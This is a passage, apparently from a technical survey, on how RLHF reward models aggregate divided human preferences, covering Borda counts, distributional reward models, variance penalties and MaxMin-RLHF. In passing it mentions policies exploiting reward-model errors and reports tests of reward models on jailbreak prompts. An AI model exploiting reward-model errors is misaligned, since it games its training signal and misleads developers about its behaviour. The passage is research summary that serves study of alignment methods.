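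Aouad and colleagues describe the same effect in terms of weights. If utilities are linear in a response's features, and the differences between paired responses follow a normal distribution, the pooled model learns a weighted average of users' utilities. Each user's weight is the average variance of their votes, so the people who are surest of what they want get the least weight. The variance is 0.197 on a pair where a user's margin is 1, and 0.018 where the margin is 4.

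The Borda count also depends on which other responses are in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses. One type values the responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other at 3, 9 and 4, so the second response has the highest average, 5. If the third response makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives and the other two are equally common, the second response also has the highest Borda count. If the third response makes up 4%, the first response has the highest count instead. The first two were almost tied, so a small change was enough to reverse their order.

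To see how common such reversals might be, they estimated the utilities of different political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. For 306 questions (20%), changing how often each option was sampled could alter the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could alter the top choice. The options were survey answers, not chatbot responses, but the result suggests that a developer could change what the policy learns just by changing which responses people vote on.

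### When the two rankings agree

Borda and average utility give the same ranking if opinions vary in the same way for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the difference between a user's value for a response and the average value for that response follows the same distribution for every response and is independent between responses. The result also requires a mild condition, met by normal and uniform distributions, that rules out odd distributions.

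The gap between two independent draws from the same distribution is symmetric around zero, so a majority of users will prefer the response with the higher average. The chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two averages, so a response with a higher average has a higher chance against every opponent. The 70/30 example breaks the assumption because opinions about A relative to B are lopsided, with many people slightly against A and a few strongly in favor.

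The pooled model can fail to rank the option with the highest average utility first, even when the majority prefers the option with higher average utility in every pair. For example, A might beat B with 51% of the vote and C with 60%, while B beats C with 99%. If the people who rank A first care about it a lot, A can also have the highest average utility. But the pooled model ranks B first, because B's average win rate is 74% and A's is 55.5%. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

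### What anonymous votes can't reveal

A better algorithm can't solve the problem in general. A wins 48.3% of the votes in the 70/30 population, and it would win the same share if every user valued B above A by 0.07. Average utility favors A in the first population and B in the second, but a dataset with one vote per anonymous user looks the same in both.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every method of learning scores from comparisons alone will, for some population, rank responses differently from average utility, even with unlimited votes. Their proof covers users who always vote for the response they value more. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to Bradley–Terry voters and to any other model in which the chance of a vote changes continuously with the margin. These are worst-case results, so a developer willing to make assumptions about how people differ may still recover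 the average. Without such assumptions, the developer needs more information than anonymous votes contain.

### Asking for ratings

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that training on ratings with squared error (regression) recovers average utility even when there is hidden context, provided the ratings measure utility. In the 70/30 example, the majority might rate A at 3 and B at 4, while the minority rates A at 5 and B at 1. The averages are 3.6 for A and 3.1 for B, which preserves the difference of 0.5.

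The result depends on people using the scale in the same way. If the minority felt just as strongly but avoided the ends of the scale, they might rate A at 4 and B at 3. The averages would then be 3.3 and 3.7, and B would win. Raj's method of fitting a line to each rater can correct for someone who marks generously, but it can't separate raters who care more from raters who just use more of the scale, because both give widely spread scores.

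Developers might also worry that ratings produce a worse reward model than votes do. Wang and colleagues tested this on the HelpSteer2 responses, which have both. They trained Llama-3.1-70B on each kind of data and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each have one preferred response.

| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
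| Bradley–Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, loss multiplied by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| The same, starting from the regression model | 93.7 |

Regression did about as well as the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch. The gain from 91.5 to 92.7 suggests that strength of preference was useful. Multiplying the loss by that strength could in principle help a minority with strong preferences. If 70% of annotators said B was slightly better (a strength of 1) and 30% said A was much better (a strength of 3), and each vote entered training separately, A would have a total weight of 0.9 to B's 0.7.

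However, the experiment provides little evidence about disagreement, because Wang and colleagues had already merged the votes on each pair and dropped the most contested pairs, and RewardBench treats one response as correct. They also found that when two responses received the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time, so a five-point scale misses many small differences.

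### Asking the same person more than once

Votes contain more information when the developer knows which ones came from the same person. If each user compares A and B twice, 34% of users in the 70/30 population will pick A both times, because most of the minority will do so. If everyone had a margin of −0.07, only 23% would. This difference makes it easy to tell apart two populations that looked identical with one vote per user.

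Shirali and colleagues use this to correct direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model and has the same Borda problem. If Δ̄ is the average margin and V is the variance of the margin between users, then

P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) V

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. Standard training uses only the first term. In the 70/30 example Δ̄ is 0.5 and V is 5.25. The first term alone predicts that A will win 62% of the votes, while both terms together predict 47%, close to the true 48.3%. A model that allows for the variance can therefore reconcile a narrow defeat in the vote with a positive average margin.

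V can be estimated from pairs of votes by the same person, even if the two votes concern different prompts, but not from anonymous votes. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict how likely one person is to make a given pair of choices, then use the same comparison for both choices. This method needs very little information about annotators, but the correction is only approximate.

Training can recover average utility exactly if someone from every user type votes on every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that all of them choose A rather than all choosing B are e raised to the sum of their margins, so training on the unanimous votes alone recovers the average. Shirali and colleagues also prove that, with more than three types, every loss that recovers the optimal policy directly from such data has to discard the votes that weren't unanimous. This wastes a lot of data when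 people disagree. A panel of ten people split 70/30 as above would be unanimous about once in 10,000 comparisons.

In a test with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, voting on each pair was repeated until all three agreed. A reward model trained on the results matched the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, up from 89.6% with ordinary pooled votes. For policies trained with DPO, the figure rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. Training a reward model for each type and averaging their scores would use all the data, but it takes more compute and requires enough votes from each type.

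Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, ask how many times each person must repeat a comparison to guarantee the right ranking. They study rankings of AI models, but the mathematics also applies to responses. If p is a user's chance of choosing A and q = 1 − p, the user's margin is

log(p/q) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

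A user chooses A twice in a row with probability p² and three times in a row with probability p³, so k votes per user are enough to estimate the first k terms. (A single vote also gives the second term, which is always half the first because p + q = 1.) Averaged over the 70/30 population, the sum is −0.03 after one term and −0.05 after two, and it first becomes positive at the fifth. It approaches the true average of 0.5 as more terms are added.

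Because the missing terms shrink exponentially, the number of repeats needed grows only with log(1/gap), where the gap is the smallest difference in average utility that must be detected. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. One of their algorithms draws the number of repeats at random for each user. In a simulation, it needed between 1 and 2.24 repeats on average, although a few users had to answer many more times.

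Repeated votes from the same person must be independent, which is hard to achieve in practice. A person who remembers their first answer will probably give it again, and five identical votes from memory look the same as a very strong preference. Repeats are also rare in existing data. Aiyer and Shao note that an early dataset from LM Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is fewer than three votes per user on average, even counting votes on different pairs.

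### Timing the choice

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to recover average utility from one vote per anonymous person. It uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person's evidence moves up and down at random but drifts toward the response they value more, at a speed equal to the difference in value. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches an upper threshold and B if it reaches a lower one. If response times are ignored, the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model.

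In the 70/30 example, the model predicts that the minority will take about half as long to decide as the majority. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time, count a vote for A as +1 and a vote for B as −1, and average the weighted votes. Apart from sampling error, the result equals the average difference in value, however people's preferences vary. They also estimate the threshold from the response times, so they don't need to know it in advance.

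The method worked well on simulated data that followed the model. It was also tested on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Its estimated preferences had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average across participants, where 1 is a perfect match. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training already reached 0.993 to 0.994, so there was little room for improvement.

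The method is much less certain to work for chatbot responses. It requires everyone to have the same threshold, because otherwise a hasty person will seem to have strong preferences and a careful person weak ones. Annotators also have to read the responses first. Someone comparing a 356-word answer about necklaces with a 53-word one will spend most of their time reading, and reading speed has nothing to do with how much they care. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but standard preference datasets don't record response times, so nobody can yet test the method on them.

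### Using only the direction of each vote

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues needs no new data. It replaces the Bradley–Terry loss with one that counts how often the model ranks a pair the same way as the voter did, regardless of how far apart it scores them. They use a smooth approximation because the exact count is hard to optimize. The best possible model under this loss ranks every pair as the majority does. Where A beat B and C by narrow majorities, the sign estimator would therefore put A first, while a pooled Bradley–Terry model would put B first because of its 99% win over C.

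The sign estimator recovers the ranking by average utility if opinions are symmetric, meaning that people are as likely to value a response at some amount above its average as at the same amount below. This condition allows some responses to be more divisive than others, which the condition for Borda counts to match average utility does not. But it rules out lopsided opinions about a response, which the Borda condition permits if they follow the same pattern for every response. Symmetry fails in the 70/30 example, where B has 51.7% of the vote and the sign estimator, like the pooled model, would choose it.

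Aouad and colleagues tested it on 200 simulated people, each a language model prompted with a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. Each simulated person gave its probability of preferring each response in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The team fitted a set of utilities to each simulated person, averaged these utilities across people, and treated the result as the truth.

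The sign estimator reduced the angle between the learned and true utilities from 63° with standard training to 41°, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. The share of pairs that the model ranked differently from the true average fell from about 12% to 8%. The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorts users into two, three or five groups and needs data on who cast each vote.

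These are substantial improvements, especially as the simulated opinions weren't exactly symmetric. But the simulated people disagreed fairly mildly, with two chosen at random differing by only about 10 percentage points in their probability of preferring a response. The gap between the methods widened when the team exaggerated these differences. Nobody has shown that real annotators' opinions are close to symmetric, and the Pell Grant example suggests that they won't be on the questions where average utility and voting differ most.

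### Extreme and exaggerated preferences

One objection to averaging is that it gives the most power to the people with the strongest feelings. If 99% of users value B above A by 1 and the other 1% value A above B by 100, the average narrowly favors A. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous", and that the lower weight a Borda count gives them can be good or bad depending on the setting. A very large number may be accurate for a student who can't otherwise afford college, but it is harder to accept from someone furious about a chatbot's choice of words.

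A bounded scale limits the problem. With ratings from 1 to 5, nobody can express a difference of more than 4, so the 1% in this example would lose easily. But the scale also can't record real differences larger than that, and choosing the limit means deciding how much any one person's preference can count.

Ratings of how strongly people prefer something may also not be comparable between people. The methods above that measure strength of preference infer it from behavior, such as how people use a scale, how consistently they choose or how quickly they answer. People who are emphatic, decisive or hasty by temperament will therefore seem to care more than they do.

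Raters can also exaggerate deliberately. In the ratings example, A won by 3.6 to 3.1 when everyone rated honestly. If the majority rates A at 1 and B at 5 instead of 3 and 4, B wins by 3.8 to 2.2. Once everyone gives only 1s and 5s, comparing the average ratings of two responses is the same as counting votes.

A different weakness of Borda counts is that annotators can change the winner by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, A, C. A's average win rate is 80% and B's is 70%, so A wins. If the 40% falsely claim to prefer C to A, A's win rate drops to 60% and B wins, even though nobody has changed their vote between A and B. With only two responses this is impossible, because there is no third response to promote.

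Siththaranjan and colleagues take this incentive from voting theory, and their experiments don't test whether annotators act on it. An annotator paid to label hundreds of unrelated prompts has little reason to do so and would have to guess how others will vote. The risk is greater when voters have a stake in the outcome and can coordinate, as an organized group might if a chatbot learned from its users' feedback on a political question.

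## The case for predicting the spread of opinion along with the average

Even a reward model that recovered average utility perfectly would give each response a single number, which wouldn't show whether people agreed about the response. Suppose every user rates both necklace answers at 3. The margin between the answers is zero, as it would be if half the users rated the long answer at 5 and the short one at 1, and the other half did the opposite. In the first case, it doesn't matter which answer the policy writes. In the second, either answer will disappoint half the users, so the policy might do better to ask how much detail someone wants.

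If reward models also predicted the spread of opinion, developers could tell these cases apart, even for responses that nobody has rated. This would be less necessary if standard reward models already indicated disagreement, such as through smaller margins on the pairs that divide people.

### How standard models score divisive pairs

Zhang and colleagues looked for such a sign in 500 held-out pairs from MultiPref and 500 from HelpSteer2. They trained some Llama-3-8B reward models on majority labels and others on every vote, then compared the models' margins on pairs where annotators agreed with their margins on pairs where annotators split. They paid particular attention to sharply split pairs, where each response had at least one annotator who clearly preferred it. These make up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

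The models favored one response about as decisively on split pairs as on agreed ones. A regression model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie. The gap was 1.22 on all pairs with diverging preferences and rose to 1.34 on the sharply split ones. Training on every vote mainly made the models less confident on every kind of pair. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model's average confidence in the response it favored fell from 79% to 67% on agreed pairs, and from 66% to 58% on ties.

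They also tested whether a small margin could identify the sharply split pairs. They measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen split pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Of two larger public reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 0.49 and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B scored 0.40, so Nemotron's margins were usually larger on the split pairs. The MultiPref test has only about 55 sharply split pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 0.04, and most of the scores are consistent with guessing.

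Many developers evaluate policies with AI judges, which are language models that compare two responses and name a winner or a tie. These judges have the same problem. The table shows how often a judge named a winner.

| Annotators' opinions of the pair | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Any diverging preferences | 73.8% | 57.3% |
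| Sharply split | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge also consistently scored certain kinds of response higher on the pairs that divided people. When one response complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the compliant one won 68% of the time and lost 18%. On ambiguous prompts, the judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations, but 6.94 to responses that asked what the user meant. A policy that learned to ask the necklace buyer how much detail they wanted could therefore score lower in such an evaluation.

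An AI judge can learn to report the share of people who would prefer a response, as the judges trained by Li and colleagues do. In their reinforcement learning method, the judge states a probability p that the second response is better, and its reward is

1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if a sampled voter preferred the second response and 0 otherwise. If 60% of voters prefer it, answering 0.6 earns 0.76 on average, while answering 1 earns only 0.6. With Gemma-2-9B, the predicted shares had a mean squared error 34% lower than the untrained model's own confidence in its verdicts. Much of the improvement may just be a correction for overconfidence, since rescaling that confidence with one fitted number reduced the error by 28%.

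But even a perfectly predicted share doesn't show how strongly people disagree. If the judge predicts that 50% will prefer the long necklace answer, people could be indifferent between the answers or sharply divided.

### Predicting a distribution of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, in which the reward model predicts a range of values for each response. The range represents the effect of hidden context, such as who the annotator was, so it shouldn't disappear as the dataset grows.

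They developed two versions. The mean-and-variance version predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and assumes that the values people place on it follow a normal distribution. When annotators prefer a to b, the loss is

loss = −log Φ([μ(a) − μ(b)] / √[σ(a)² + σ(b)²])

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that a will win 92% of the votes. If both standard deviations are 3, it predicts 59%. A close vote is therefore compatible with a large difference in averages, which is impossible in a Bradley–Terry model.

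The categorical version chooses a set of evenly spaced values, u₁ to uₙ, and predicts the probability that a response has each one:

loss = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | a) p(uⱼ | b) w(uᵢ, uⱼ)

Here w is 1 if uᵢ is higher than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if uᵢ is lower. This version can represent two opposing camps, for example by putting half the probability on 1 and half on 5, whereas a normal distribution with the same average and variance would put most people in between.

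To measure how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, they compare the variance of the averages with the variance around them:

r² = Var[μ(a)] / (Var[μ(a)] + average of σ(a)²)

r² is the share of the variation in value that the responses explain, so an r² of 0.5 means hidden context accounts for the other half. In a simulation, the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone valued an option a below 0.8 at a. For higher options, half the people assigned a value of 2a and half assigned 0. The average value was a in both ranges, but the true r² was only 0.34 because people disagreed so much about the top fifth of options. The trained models correctly predicted high variance for those options.

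Hidden context includes both carelessness and differences in taste, so a low r² shows that something other than the response affects the votes, but not what it is.

### A test on conflicting instructions

The main test, from 2023, used Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Annotators were told to choose the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves together isn't given these instructions, so they are hidden context.

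Siththaranjan and colleagues then had the models score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

| Training data | Model and scoring | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Standard | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Standard | 3.7% | 49.5% |
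| Combined | Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Combined | Mean and variance, by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Combined | Mean and variance, by low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Combined | Categorical, by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Combined | Categorical, by low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The conflict between the helpfulness and harmlessness data showed up as a lower r² when the two were combined. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the combination. For the categorical model, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two models give such different values for the same data, r² is more useful for comparing datasets with one model than as an absolute measure.

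The distributional models' safety improvement came from risk-averse scoring. When scored by their averages, both models preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. Risk-averse scoring here ranks responses by the value that 99% of the predicted distribution exceeds, which is μ − 2.33σ for a normal distribution. A harmful response with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 then scores about −0.7, which is lower than the 1.8 for a safe response with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

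Risk-averse scoring worked here partly because the two sets of instructions conflicted most over harmful responses, where caution is right. It might not improve a chatbot whose annotators disagreed about the length of responses. Developers who know which instructions each annotator followed can instead train separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combine their scores. The harmlessness model gave the higher score to only 3.7% of the harmful responses, though it was useless for judging helpfulness.

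### Learning from ties, strength of preference and ratings

The 2023 loss uses only the winner of each comparison. When Zhang and colleagues tried the mean-and-variance version on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, it detected sharply split pairs slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.549 and 0.573. But it predicted annotators' choices correctly only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 66% and 68% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels.

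Their own version also predicts an average and a standard deviation for each response, but learns from ties and strength of preference. It treats the difference D between one person's values for A and B as normally distributed:

average of D = μ(A) − μ(B)

variance of D = σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

During training, ρ is larger when more annotators call the pair a tie, because people who see two responses as similar will probably value them similarly. The model predicts a tie when D is between −0.5 and 0.5, a slight preference when D is between 0.5 and 1.5 in either direction, and a clear preference beyond that. Training fits the predicted shares of these answers to the annotators' actual shares.

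This extra information distinguishes the two cases that get the same single score. If D has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, 68% of people will call a tie and almost nobody will have a clear preference. If the standard deviation is 3 instead, only 13% will call a tie and 62% will clearly prefer one response or the other.

The new version was as accurate as Bradley–Terry and raised AUROC to 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2. A separate classifier, trained on HelpSteer2's individual ratings, predicts how many raters would give a response each score from 1 to 5. It treats a response as divisive when the probability of a 1 multiplied by the probability of a 5 is high. Its AUROC was 0.648, and its accuracy was slightly lower, at 66%.

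These detectors are better than chance but still weak. Suppose 15% of pairs are sharply split and a developer flags the 15% with the highest predicted divisiveness. With an AUROC of 0.648, only about 27% of the flagged pairs would be sharply split, assuming the detector's scores are normally distributed with equal variance for both kinds of pair.

The classifier's most extreme predictions may be more useful. The team applied it to WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge, and examined the 50 prompts the classifier ranked as most divisive. In 21 of them, some models complied with the request while others refused, and the judge preferred the compliant response every time. Another eight prompts were ambiguous. In six of these, a model asked for clarification, and its response lost in five. The team recommends removing such prompts from general tests of ability.

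### Why votes don't reveal the size of the spread

A mean-and-variance model trained only on winners and losers has a deeper problem. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying all its averages and standard deviations by the same positive number changes none of its predictions:

[cμ(A) − cμ(B)] / √[c²σ(A)² + c²σ(B)²] = [μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[σ(A)² + σ(B)²]

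For example, the model predicts that A will win 76% of the votes whether the averages are 3 and 2 with both standard deviations at 1, or 30 and 20 with both at 10. Because annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the scale factor c can differ between prompts, so a standard deviation of 2 on one prompt may not mean more disagreement than a standard deviation of 1 on another.

Changing the scale of the rewards can change which response a variance penalty favors. Suppose A has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, B has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the penalty is half the variance. A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.88. If all four numbers are ten times as large, A scores −20 and B scores 7.5, although the predicted votes are the same. Ranking the responses by a low quantile instead keeps their order, because the average and standard deviation grow by the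 same factor.

Ties and strength of preference help to fix the scale, since the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.5 don't grow with the other numbers. But with two responses per prompt, comparisons still determine only the pair's combined variance, not whether people disagree about A, B or both. The network can separate these cases only through patterns it learns from other prompts.

Fang and colleagues solve both problems by asking whether each response is good enough to pass two fixed thresholds, which they call anchors. Suppose the thresholds are 2 and 4. If 84% of people value a response above 2 and 16% value it above 4, a normal distribution must have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the average is still 3, but the standard deviation is 2. In general,

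σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

where τ₁ and τ₂ are the thresholds and z₁ and z₂ are the shares converted by the inverse of Φ. There are two equations and two unknowns, so the answer is unique. The reward model learns from votes and threshold labels together.

In the experiments, the threshold labels came from other AI models because preference datasets often lack them. The team scored each response with either the Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek judge and set the thresholds so that fixed proportions of responses passed. Each label therefore records whether one model's score passed a threshold, rather than the share of people who thought the response passed. The labels can set the scale, but a spread learned from them partly reflects how hard it is to predict Skywork's or DeepSeek's score. HelpSteer2's individual ratings would be a more direct source for the spread of opinion,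 because they show how many raters gave a response at least a 2 or at least a 4.

Fang and colleagues compared their anchored models with three other methods on Llama-3.2-3B. After training on MultiPref, the anchored models were 78.4 to 82.1% accurate on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry with soft labels, 75.9% for Bradley–Terry with majority labels, and 73.2% for a mean-and-variance model without anchors. Results on another benchmark, PPE-P, were mixed. After training on MultiPref, Bradley–Terry with soft labels scored 59.3%, ahead of the 58.2% for the version anchored with DeepSeek's smaller model. After training on HelpSteer3 instead, the anchored models were ahead on both benchmarks.

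It is hard to know how much of the improvement is due to modeling the spread, because the anchored models also learned from Skywork's or DeepSeek's judgements and the other three didn't. A fairer comparison would give the same labels to a model that predicts only an average.

The anchored models also did better when used to train a small policy with PPO and to choose responses in best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n, ranking responses by lower quantiles gave better results. The measure of success was the score from a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, which gives one number per response. The results therefore suggest that this caution protects against errors in the smaller reward model, but don't show that it serves a divided population better.

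### When reward models disagree with one another

Reward models can also score the same response differently for reasons that have little to do with people's opinions. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to a response naming the creators of Superman, a matter people have little reason to disagree about. The differences came from limited data and randomness in training.

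A group of models like this is called an ensemble, and the variance of its scores measures the model's uncertainty. This variance is a poor measure of how much raters disagree, as is the network uncertainty that Viswanathan and colleagues used to create ties. Ten models could all learn an average of 3 for an answer that half the users would rate 1 and the other half 5.

Researchers usually use an ensemble to stop a policy from exploiting errors in any single reward model. Coste and colleagues tried averaging the models' scores, using the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. Banerjee and colleagues leave the average score as it is and multiply PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting policy by the variance. The policy then changes less where the score is uncertain, whether a high score would make a response more common or a low score would make it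 rarer.

To test this, they trained 80 GPT-2 policies with the ordinary penalty and 80 with the adjusted one, and measured success with a larger reward model. The average reward was statistically the same, but the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%.

Other experiments used AI judges instructed to represent a diverse population and give a wide range of scores when people were likely to disagree. These ranges are closer to the spread of raters' opinions, and the adjusted penalty again reduced the risk of ending up worse. The size of the reduction varied, with the risk falling from 36% to 7% in one case and from 48% to 41% in another. But the experiments used the middle of the judge's range as the true reward, so they treated disagreement as noise around a correct answer.

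### Subtracting a penalty for spread

Whatever the source of the variance, a developer has to decide how much to subtract for it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives the three rules of Coste and colleagues from one formula. It imagines an adversary who can replace the predicted distribution of scores with a worse one, but pays a cost of β for each unit of difference between the two distributions, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The worst the adversary can do is reduce the score to

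−β log(average of e^(−r/β))

where r ranges over the possible scores. When β is very large, changing the distribution is too expensive and the result is the ordinary average. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest possible score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is exactly

μ − σ² / (2β)

which is an average minus a variance penalty. The formula thus replaces a penalty that developers would otherwise tune by hand with one set by β. The paper uses the same β as PPO for simplicity, but notes that the two values can differ.

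The paper intends σ² to represent the reward model's uncertainty. Applying the formula to rater spread is a further step, and it can have severe effects. Take a response that half the users rate at 5 and half at 1:

| β | Full formula | Average minus σ²/(2β) | Weight on the unhappy half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.80 | 2.80 | 60% |
| 1 | 1.68 | 1.00 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 1.07 | −17.00 | almost 100% |

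The last column shows how much of the adversary's distribution falls on the users who gave a 1. With β = 0.1, the variance penalty produces a score far below the lowest rating, because the ratings aren't normally distributed. The paper warns about this problem but recommends the simpler formula for small ensembles, which have too few scores to estimate the full distribution well.

The same paper also derives μ + σ²/(2β) from a Bayesian argument without an adversary, so uncertainty raises the score. The mathematics therefore does not require a penalty for uncertainty, and choosing to subtract one reflects a judgement that overrating a response is worse than underrating it.

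Shrinkage and a penalty for rater spread can both lower the score of a response that people disagree about. Shrinkage fades as ratings accumulate, but the penalty applies however many people have rated the response. The table compares them using the earlier overall mean of 3.5 and true-quality variance of 0.25, with a penalty of half a standard deviation.

| Ratings in the population | True average | Shrunk, 5 raters | Shrunk, 1,000 raters | After the penalty |
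|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half 5, half 1 | 3.0 | 3.38 | 3.01 | 2.0 |
| 80% 5, 20% 1 | 4.2 | 3.73 | 4.19 | 3.4 |

The shrunken scores assume that the sample average equals the true average. Shrinkage moves both responses' scores toward the overall mean, raising the first and lowering the second, whereas the penalty lowers both. A developer who wants to correct for a small sample should therefore use shrinkage, and one who wants to avoid upsetting anyone should use a penalty.

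### Whether a penalty gives objectors a veto

The obvious objection to penalizing spread is that it gives a partial veto to people who dislike a response. Suppose everyone would rate a bland answer at 3.5. Another answer gets a 5 from most users and a 1 from the rest. The number of objectors needed to make the bland answer win depends on the scoring rule:

| Scoring rule | Share of objectors needed |
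|---|---|
| Average | 37.5% |
| Average minus half a standard deviation | 18% |
| Average minus one standard deviation | 9% |
| Value that 99% of users' ratings exceed | 1% |

With a low quantile, the developer directly chooses how small a group can block a response. Letting a small group do so may be sensible when its members point out a serious danger that the majority has missed, but it makes much less sense when 1% of users dislike numbered lists.

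Variance penalties can also hurt the people they might seem to protect, because unusually high ratings increase variance just as unusually low ones do. Suppose 80% of students rate the answer about the Pell Grant at 3, the low-income 20% rate it at 5, and everyone rates a generic answer at 3. The Pell Grant answer has an average of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.8, so subtracting one standard deviation reduces its score to 2.6. The generic answer keeps its score of 3 and ranks higher, even though no student prefers it.

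The full formula with β avoids this mistake, because raising someone's rating can never lower the result. With β = 1, the grant answer scores 3.19 and beats the generic one. A low quantile would score both answers at 3. Neither rule removes the veto, since both give most of the influence to the least satisfied users.

These problems count against automatic penalties, but a predicted spread has other uses. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers examine the responses with the highest predicted variance before deploying a model. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing divisive pairs from training or handling them specially. For example, a developer might have the policy refuse whenever some users would consider an answer unsafe, but ask a question when users disagree about length.

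## The case for keeping separate scores for people who disagree

A predicted spread shows how much people disagree about each response, but not whether the same people are disappointed every time. Suppose a chatbot writes two replies in a conversation, and half of its users like each one. If the same half likes both, the other half gets no reply it likes. If each half likes a different reply, everyone gets one they like. *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) points out that distributional preference learning can't tell these cases apart, because it predicts a range of values for each response separately. The paper accepts that this isn't a problem when the policy only has to write one response.

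Proponents of separate scores would keep a complete set for each group of people who agree with one another. They argue that when groups want opposite things, any single score will be wrong for at least one of them, so developers should keep the scores apart until they have deliberately chosen a rule for resolving the conflict. Pooling the votes also resolves it, but the outcome then depends on who happened to vote.

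### What a single score misses

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove that a single reward model can't match every group's preferences, however much data it has. A pooled model learns the average of the groups' voting probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the votes. If rewards are linear in a response's features, the distance between the pooled model's parameters and those of a group with share η is at least

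ε(1 − η) / (4D)

where D is a limit on the size of the features and ε measures how distinctive the group's votes are. With two groups voting on one pair, ε is the difference between their voting probabilities. It is 0.8 if 90% of one group and 10% of the other would choose the long necklace answer. The factor 1 − η is 0.5 for a group that casts half the votes and 0.9 for one that casts a tenth, so the guaranteed error is larger for small groups.

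*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result about prediction. If the two groups in this example are the same size, the best single prediction is that 50% of people will choose the long answer, which gives an average loss of 0.69. A model given each voter's group would have an average loss of 0.33.

Both results compare one shared score with a separate score for each group. But if the groups' ideal policies differ, any shared policy is less than ideal for at least one group, even if it was trained on separate scores. The proofs therefore show that disagreement causes some loss, but not that pooling the ratings is a bad way to distribute it.

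### Grouping annotators by how they vote

MaxMin-RLHF first sorts annotators into groups and then trains one policy for all of them:

1. Start with several reward models, one for each group.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that makes their recorded votes most probable.
3. Retrain each reward model on the votes of the annotators assigned to it, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
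4. Find the group with the lowest expected reward under the current policy, update the policy with PPO to raise that group's reward, and repeat.

Suppose an annotator has cast five votes. One reward model gives each vote a probability of 70%, and another gives each 40%. The probability of all five is 17% under the first model and 1% under the second, so the annotator joins the first model's group. This step requires several votes per person and a record of who cast them.

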